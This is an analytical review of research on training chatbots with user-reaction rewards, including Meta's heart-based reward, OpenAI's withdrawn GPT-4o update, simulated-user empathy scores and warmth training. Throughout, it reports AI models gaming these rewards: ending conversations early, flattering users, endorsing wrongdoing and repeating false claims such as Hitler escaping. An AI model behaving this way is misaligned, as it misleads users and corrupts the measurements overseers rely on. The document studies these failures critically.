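| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version about 1,100 and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent. The aggressive version's gain is much too large to be due to chance.

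Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry method, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that the baseline's reply would be preferred about 56 per cent of the time. It would be preferred over the moderate version's reply about 52 per cent of the time. These losses are modest, but they occurred in versions meant to please people more.

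Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, or roughly one more unsafe reply per 70 adversarial prompts. Tripling the weight on P[Love] did not raise them further. The paper gives no margin of error for these rates, so the rise could be partly noise. Still, its summary describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is a generous reading of the table.

Users would mainly have noticed the change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, while their average length changed by no more than 2 per cent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was rewarding a pleasant manner in conversations where a person may depend heavily on good advice.

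### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version also tended to end conversations before the user had finished. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye", then did the same after each of the next two messages. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The habit of saying goodbye came from the way people use hearts. Users often leave a heart when they are about to go, and the assistant tends to say goodbye at the same moment because the user has just thanked it or said goodnight. As a result, messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. In an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, the reward model learned to give farewells a high score, even though the user's decision to leave explained both the heart and the farewell.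 Training then made farewells more common whether or not the user was leaving.

Han and colleagues give an example in which a user greets the assistant. The baseline reply contains a greeting and a question about how the assistant can help. A reply with a higher P[Love] score contains a greeting, a remark that it was nice chatting and a wish for a wonderful day. In another example, a user says the day is going badly. The baseline reply ends with a question about what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply ends with an offer of a list of resources. Resources may help some people, but the question invites the user to keep talking. The reply with the question scores lower because users seldom stop mid-conversation to leave a heart.

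Farewells with "bye" cannot account for most of the extra hearts, though. If these replies attract hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent adds only about 2 per cent to the total, and the aggressive version gained 28 per cent. Their contribution is probably even smaller, since an unexpected farewell should please people less than one at the right moment. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone and from closing remarks that do not use the word. Some of that may be a real improvement, but hollow encouragement is harder to count than "bye". The team acknowledge that a sentiment classifier and reading samples by hand are too crude to track finer changes in the model's behaviour.

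### What the correlation of 0.95 could not show

Before training, P[Love] predicted live hearts almost perfectly, and it still predicted them reasonably well afterwards. Its average score rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the live gains.

The heart itself became a less reliable sign of a good reply. The comparison across ten versions never tested this, because it only compared predicted hearts with actual hearts. It also covered only versions that nobody had trained to earn hearts. Nothing in particular pushed those versions to end conversations early, so they probably said goodbye at similar rates, and differences in hearts between them would have come from other things, including some that users had good reason to like. A correlation measured within that group is weak evidence about the version trained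 on hearts, which said goodbye four times as often. Training pushed that version towards whatever earned hearts, including behaviour that the earlier versions had hardly ever shown.

Repeating the correlation check with a hundred versions instead of ten would not reveal this problem unless some of those versions had been trained on the reward. Meta found it by training models on P[Love] at two strengths and reading their outputs.

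### Meta's answer: balance the rewards

Han and colleagues accept that preventing this behaviour completely is an unsolved problem, but argue that balancing several rewards keeps it under control. They set the weight on hearts by trial and error. At a weight of 0.1, they found no conversations in which the assistant repeatedly said goodbye, helpfulness fell only slightly, and users still left more hearts. This procedure is reasonable and inexpensive for a company that wants a friendlier assistant.

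In the table, the moderate version still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, asked only half as many follow-up questions and had the highest rate of safety violations of the three. The team read its replies, saw no repetitive farewells and judged that it had no visible reward hacking, their term for gaming the reward. The lower weight had made the habit milder and therefore harder to spot.

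The way they combined the rewards may also have left a gap. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not normally grade the chatty conversations in which P[Love] was rewarding farewells. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest giving a reply credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

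Another Meta team was more cautious about user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. To keep the reward model from learning superficial cues, the team filtered these pairs for differences in length and emoji count. They tried predicting five user signals, including hearts, and kept two: a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these only to select training examples, and they call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

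The signal for continuing a conversation has the opposite bias to the heart. It favours replies that keep someone typing over replies that let them go to bed. Nie and colleagues do not report that this distorted their models, and the annotators' preferences carried more weight, but their stated goal was engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight models they released after launch increased it, by up to 19.4 per cent on their measure of depth. Kirk and colleagues' worry about social reward hacking applies here, because longer conversations are one of the short-term rewards they describe.

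### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

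In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

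OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights or separate measurements for the individual changes. The thumbs ratings likely caused much of the problem, but this has not been established. Meta's study is better evidence about cause because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The OpenAI case is more useful as evidence about testing, because the update passed testing before release.

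OpenAI's experience also bears on Meta's answer, because OpenAI was already balancing several rewards. By its own account, the main reward had kept sycophancy down until new signals weakened its influence. Weights that work for one set of rewards may stop working when a developer adds another, even if the new reward looks harmless when tested separately.

### What the tests showed before the launch

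Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who then tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, among other things. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering, and flattered users give more thumbs-up, the flattery will count as an improvement in the test. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but no better at detecting sycophancy.

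OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

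The Decoder's summary of reporting by The New York Times is less forgiving. It says that the version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned against releasing it because they found it too sycophantic. If that is accurate, the warning was much clearer than OpenAI's account suggests. It also raises a doubt about the remedy in the first account, which was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, because flattery can increase return visits as well as thumbs-up, even though return visits are a longer-term measure.

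After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative judgements even when A/B tests look good. That commitment matters more than any single new test, because in April the people who talked to the model had noticed a problem that did not show up in the measurements.

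### Sycophancy as a penalty, and the tests of 2026

According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI next trained its models to be less sycophantic by grading replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast model's replies were sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying users.

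These are large improvements, and the measurements on real conversations are more persuasive than the fixed test. But the sycophancy score had become a training target, so a lower score is weaker evidence of reduced sycophancy than it would have been before. OpenAI did not state whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises.

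In October 2025 OpenAI introduced test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT. With GPT-5.1, it made both part of its safety review before release. By 2026 it was running these tests as whole conversations, which can expose problems that build up over a long exchange. A simulated user, designed to be difficult, talks with the model and responds to what it writes. A grader then checks each of the model's replies against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the percentage that comply.

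OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its predecessor in offline tests, with a decline on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed conversations during live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would investigate the disparities between its offline and online results. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

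A chatbot can comply with a policy and still treat someone badly. If it tells a person that their mediocre business plan is brilliant, it has probably not broken a rule about emotional dependence. OpenAI also builds these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Deployment Simulation, a newer method from OpenAI, estimates how often an unreleased model will give objectionable replies. It takes recent real conversations, has the model write a new final reply to each, and counts how many of the replies an LLM judge finds objectionable. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could do the same with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. It used about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models,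 and compared the estimated failure rates with those OpenAI had measured in real use. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, which is imprecise but small compared with the range of the rates themselves, a factor of about 10,000.

Reviewing real conversations gives some protection against the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A chatbot that misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users can pass a test made of standard questions, but a sample of 100,000 real conversations should include some with the kind of people it targets. A sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 3 out of every 100,000 replies. The judge must still recognise the failure, and judges in the 2024 experiment often missed the subtler kinds of manipulation.

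Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 categories of failure, including emotional reliance, mental health and concealed uncertainty, but not sycophancy. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user, so the slower effects that OpenAI said it had overlooked in April 2025 had little time to appear.

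## A simulated user's emotion score as a measure of empathy

Real users react to only a few replies and rarely explain why. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent replaced them with a language model that plays a user and, after each reply, outputs a score from 0 to 100 for how that user would feel. They used the score to rank chatbots by empathy and then to train a chatbot.

### How SAGE produces the score

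*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls the method SAGE. A language model first invents a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking, then writes a background story with a conflict. The character has an overall goal, which in this benchmark is a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention that it must not state outright. The background also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's emotion.

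After each reply from the chatbot, the model playing the character answers questions about what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the character's goal and hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. The model then changes the running score by −10 to +10 points. It answers further questions to write the character's next message, in a mood that matches the new score. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score it breaks off the conversation. The chatbot's result is the final score, averaged over 100 scenarios.

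Suppose the character has shouted at a colleague, her score is 50, and her hidden intention is to hear that she did nothing wrong. A reply that asks how the colleague saw the argument might lower her score by 6 points, to 44. A reply that says the colleague deserved it might raise her score by 8 points, to 58. The second reply scores 14 points higher, regardless of who was at fault.

Eleven of the 100 test scenarios use this hidden intention, and in another 13 the character wants praise for what they did. Flattery should not work in every scenario, because in 25 the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, and in 15 they want useful advice. To score well, a chatbot has to work out which of these the character wants. That is part of empathy, but giving people what they want is sometimes a mistake, and the calculation doesn't check for this. The simulator's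 instructions define emotion as whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue", so a high score means a pleasant conversation, regardless of what happens to the character afterwards.

### From benchmark to training reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) divided the final emotion score by 100 and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Some versions had to write out their thinking before each reply. All versions had instructions to improve a friend's mood or make the friendship closer.

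| | SAGE benchmark | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained with a thinking step | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Trained without a thinking step | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The share of the model's benchmark conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 per cent before training to 9 per cent afterwards. The best version closed 95 per cent of the gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark, but only 53 per cent in general chat, where the simulated user makes everyday conversation. The gain in chat suggests that the model learned something it could use outside the training scenarios, although the chat score also came from a simulated user of the same kind.

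Versions trained without a thinking step tended to give stock reassurance, such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to include the thinking step, but it is also a reason to doubt the score, because a model with this habit scored within a point of o3. With a different training algorithm, the version without a thinking step scored 68.3, level with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models' replies presumably contained more than stock phrases, but if the score measured attention to a particular person's troubles, the habit should have lowered it more.

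### What "verifiable" covers

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The term "verifiable rewards" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see if it works. Wang and colleagues argue that their emotion scores are verifiable too, because each score follows deterministically from written reasoning about the persona, the goal and the conversation so far. Anyone can read that reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. They expect this transparency and the variety of simulated users to protect against reward hacking.

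Nobody can check whether a simulated user's emotion score is accurate, because the character does not exist and has no feelings to compare it with. One can verify that the simulator followed its procedure and gave a reply that score, but a procedure can produce the same wrong score every time. The simulator's written reasoning does not show that the score is right either, since it may not be how the simulator reached it.

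The main evidence that the emotion score is meaningful is its correlation with psychological measures, which Wang and colleagues cite as validation. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship such as that between client and counsellor, and 0.79 with ratings of the empathy in individual replies. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 12 of the questionnaire's statements in place of a client, after reading the "inner thoughts" the simulator produced during the conversation. By default, the simulator was also DeepSeek-V3. The 0.82 therefore measures how well the model's scores agree with its own reading of the thoughts it generated alongside them. This agreement is very little evidence about people, although a low correlation would have shown that the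 simulator was broken.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that SAGE ranks chatbots differently from Chatbot Arena, placing GPT-4.1 second instead of ninth. They conclude that SAGE measures a social ability that Arena misses. That may be true, but a faulty measure of empathy would also produce rankings different from Arena's.

### Learning empathy or learning the simulator

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in RLVER's training and, by default, in its tests. The test scenarios were new, but they used the same eight hidden intentions as the training scenarios. A model could therefore raise its score by getting better at understanding people, or by learning which replies get high emotion scores from DeepSeek-V3 when it simulates a user with one of those intentions.

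Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their default simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses the character's goal. They also tested a stricter simulator, which reveals less about itself and whose mood improves only if the chatbot addresses that goal. Given the same supportive replies, the default simulator reacted positively to 52.4 per cent and the stricter one to 33.1 per cent. The best model's score fell from 79.2 with the default simulator to 59.6 with the stricter one. Any chatbot would probably score lower on the stricter test, and without a score for the untrained model it is hard to say how much of the original gain remained.

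The model trained on the stricter simulator scored 66.4 with the default simulator and 44.7 with the strict one. It did worse than the other model even with the simulator it had trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

They also tracked how the chatbot tried to help. Praise became more common and what they call deep empathy about eight times as common, while advice and problem analysis, which they regard as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discouraged, stayed rare. Yet in 38 of the 100 test scenarios, the character wants advice or analysis. The best model learned to give advice that raised the emotion score instead of lowering it, but a model that seldom advises or analyses and still averages 79.2 is probably pleasing many of these characters in some other way. The researchers did find that the gains in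 score did not come merely from longer replies.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, criticise SAGE for letting the same model play the user and award the score, which they think invites collusion. Their own test for companion chatbots separates the roles, and the model that plays the user is not given the evaluation criteria. They had earlier rewarded their chatbot for replies that an off-the-shelf language model judged to be written by a human, and the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They saved those replies as test cases and trained a judge of their own. Because that reward was for sounding human, the episode does not prove that an emotion score fails in the same way.

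### Three new judges and fifteen people

A better check on RLVER came in September 2026 from a competing method called CARE. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that people's needs change during a conversation, so the reward should change too. At each turn, CARE writes a new marking scheme for the next reply, with separate weights for understanding the person's situation, validating their feelings and helping them to act. The model that writes these schemes learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. Another language model marks the replies, and its mark replaces the emotion score as the reward.

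Huang and colleagues applied CARE to the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared CARE with RLVER and MICA, another training method for emotional support. Besides the SAGE benchmark, they used EQBench3, which combines role-play with analysis of transcripts, and EMPA, which follows a simulated person's progress over a whole conversation. Three language models from different companies served as judges.

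| Test and judge | Untrained Qwen | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| SAGE, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| EQBench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
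| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

RLVER scored well below its original 79.2 with all three judges, although differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. It still beat the untrained model on the SAGE benchmark by 33 to 46 points, so the training did more than exploit the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. On EQBench3, however, RLVER did about as well as the untrained model, and on EMPA it beat that model with only one of the three judges. It seems to have learned to do well in SAGE's kind of conversation, and little of that carried over to other tests of empathy.

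CARE came first in nearly every row, with a variant of the same method ahead on one test. The size of its success depends heavily on which model is the judge. Its EMPA score was 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gave the untrained model a higher score than either of the other judges did, so general strictness doesn't explain its low score for CARE. The gap between CARE and the untrained model was much smaller in its scores. CARE was trained on scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is related to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of the gain may reflect similarities in how the two models score replies. Gemini's scores were nearly as high as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

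Huang and colleagues also had 15 people with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations and choose among three possible next replies, without knowing which model had written them. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 per cent and MICA's 23.9 per cent. This supports the claim that CARE improved something people notice.

The result for the other two is more damaging to the emotion score. MICA scored 18 to 32 points higher than RLVER on the SAGE benchmark, depending on the judge, yet people chose the two equally often. The comparison is imperfect, because the annotators were judging single replies to somebody else's troubles, and their choice of the best of three is weak evidence of how they would have ranked the two they rejected. The untrained Qwen model was not an option, so the experiment doesn't show whether people prefer RLVER to the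 model it started from.

### What warmth training does to accuracy

An emotion score does not check whether a comforting reply is true. Wang and colleagues tested whether their training had damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding held up. The Oxford Internet Institute's experiments on warmth suggest that such tests can miss the damage.

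For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had a language model rewrite the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer. They then trained five language models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The rewriting instructions asked for more empathy and validation but also for the exact meaning and factual accuracy of the original, according to The Indian Express's *'Warmer' AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives detailed figures.

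To confirm that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, an old language model, to compare how probable a text is after the words "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". People who did not know which model was which also rated the new replies as warmer.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60 per cent relative to the original error rates. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

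The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed emotion. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replies that he died in Berlin, while the warm one replies that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

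Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

- They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower, so retraining as such was not the cause.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length left an increase of 7 points.
- Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
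- Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Instructing two of the models to be warm, without any retraining, also raised errors, though less and less consistently.

The cold-style control is strong evidence that the warm rewriting caused the errors, but it does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether a related problem comes from how researchers build the training data. They find that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into harmful output, which fits poorly with the Oxford result on refusals. To fix this, they rewrite the users' messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies, so that the training data includes examples of warmth without agreement. They report that this reduces the problem, though their abstract concerns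 safety and does not show that the method restores factual accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate warm text, whereas RLVER trained its model on a simulated user's reactions, so their figures may not hold for RLVER. Their models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But their warm models gave worse medical answers while keeping their mathematics scores, so RLVER's steady mathematics score is poor evidence that its comforting replies are accurate.

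### A penalty for emotional mirroring

If emotional agreement is the problem, one could subtract it from the reward. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose this for chatbots that talk to young people. They argue that adults who rate chatbot replies prefer validation, whereas adolescents need some friction to learn to manage their own emotions. Their reward is

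R = R_helpful − 0.1 × max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − 0.3)

Here x is the user's message and y is the reply. The sentiment encoder E is a model trained on tweets that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its emotional tone. The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. There is no penalty for a similarity up to 0.3, so a reply does not have to oppose the user's mood. The penalty is 0.05 at a similarity of 0.8 and never exceeds 0.07. Mirroring the user's mood still increases the total reward if it raises the helpfulness reward by more than the penalty.

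Jiao and colleagues have not run any experiments, but the formula shows where a model could game it. The encoder compares tone, while the harm they describe comes mostly from agreeing with a distorted belief. The table gives four invented replies to a teenager who writes, "Everyone at school hates me. I'm never going back," along with the result expected from the penalty for each.

| Reply | Accepts the belief? | Expected result |
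|---|---|---|
| "That's horrible. Being hated by everyone must hurt so much." | Yes | Penalty |
| "Staying at home is the logical response to that." | Yes | Little or no penalty |
| "Great decision! You'll love having the days to yourself." | Yes | No penalty |
| "That sounds really painful. What happened today?" | No | Probably a penalty |

A model trained on this reward could learn to endorse the same belief in a flat or cheerful voice. It could also mirror the user in one sentence and then add several neutral ones to dilute the overall tone. A reply that acknowledges the pain and asks for evidence is roughly what Jiao and colleagues want, but it may lose points for its sympathetic opening. A reply that congratulates someone on good news may lose points too.

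Other parts of the proposal could catch some of this. A language model would compare pairs of replies and prefer those that separate feelings from facts, which should count against the second and third replies if that model detects the problem. But one of the proposed tests, "affective orthogonality", is 1 minus the similarity computed by the same encoder, so a model that has learned to exploit the encoder will pass it. The target is also an average similarity below 0.3, which a chatbot could meet by mirroring a fifth of its users at 0.8 and the rest at 0.1, for an average of 0.24. The proposal also plans to have clinical psychologists rate the replies and to measure over time whether young users get better at regulating their emotions. These measures would be harder to game because neither depends on the encoder.

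## When users' own trust ratings reward agreement

The simulated users in SAGE could at best predict how a real person would rate a reply. Even a score that perfectly predicted the trust users report would be a poor measure of trustworthiness if people report more trust in a chatbot that wrongly takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and then tested how this affects people.

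### How often chatbots endorse what users did

The study covered 11 models. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven, which anyone can download, came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. An LLM judge classified each reply by whether it explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the number of affirming replies divided by the number that explicitly took a position for or against.

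On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher on average. The overall figure in the paper is 49 per cent. The paper's wording suggests a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58 per cent on these requests. But its chart labels each model with the difference from the human rate, and if that difference is in percentage points, the models endorsed the action about 87 per cent of the time.

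The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers were voted to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate is zero by construction. The models endorsed the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The average endorsement rate was 47 per cent, counting only replies that took an explicit position. The typical model did so for only 1,432 statements, so it openly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. Replies that took no position were not necessarily harmless, because Cheng and colleagues found while preparing their experiments that people often read a "neutral" reply as approval.

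### What agreement did to 2,405 people

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had voted that the author of the post was at fault, while GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants did not know about the vote. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. One experiment also varied the style of the reply, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. In the other, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the wording was the same.

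In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In half the conditions, the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, and in the other half it disapproved.

All the ratings used scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable reply, in points.

| | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
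|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The messages that participants wrote showed the same pattern. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeable one. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

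The effects on any one person's trust are modest. The confidence intervals for the live chat imply that individual trust ratings had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points. If so, a random user of the agreeable chatbot would report more trust than a random user of the disapproving one about 58 per cent of the time. But an A/B test with roughly 200 users per version would usually detect a difference of this size, and companies run such tests on far more people.

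### From reported trust to trustworthiness

These results support an argument that reported trust is a bad thing to optimise:

1. Users report more trust in a chatbot that agrees with them.
2. They cannot reliably tell unwarranted agreement from sound advice.
3. A chatbot that agrees when it should not deserves less trust.
4. So making a chatbot more agreeable can raise reported trust while lowering trustworthiness.

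The experiments are good evidence that users trust a chatbot that agrees with them more than one that disapproves. They had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from users marking down a chatbot for criticising them. That matters for explaining why users gave these ratings, but much less for a developer, who would see the agreeable version rated higher either way.

They also raise doubt about what trust ratings measure. When participants thought a person had written the reply, they rated its author's integrity 1.09 points higher than when they thought an AI had written the same words, a bigger effect than agreement had in the same experiment. But the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the quarrel, so a low trust rating doesn't mean that a user is ignoring the advice.

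The evidence that people fail to detect unwarranted agreement is weaker. Participants often called the agreeable models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their model as more objective were swayed more by its agreement. But each participant used only one kind of model. People might well become suspicious if they saw one response endorsing their conduct beside another criticising it, or read the model's advice to the other party in the quarrel. Users can notice flattery when there is enough of it, as they showed by complaining about GPT-4o's April 2025 update before OpenAI withdrew it. Even so, optimising for trust ratings would not necessarily lead to honest advice, because it would favour as much agreement as users fail to notice.

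The claim that the agreeable chatbot deserved less trust depends on whether the users were actually in the wrong. For the imagined quarrels, the standard for judging this is the Reddit vote.

### Is a Reddit vote a fair standard?

The voters read only one side of each quarrel, and they don't represent people in general. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms and biases, but report that their results held up when they repeated the comparison with judgements from paid online workers. All the participants in the experiments lived in the United States, so neither check covers cultures with different ideas about when someone owes an apology.

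One objection is that blame may be the wrong thing to measure. A good counsellor might not tell a distressed client that she was at fault, even while believing it, and might instead ask her how the other person felt. Such a reply may count as neutral in the endorsement rate, or as a failure to disapprove. But this objection does little to defend the agreeable replies in this study, because they tended not to mention the other person.

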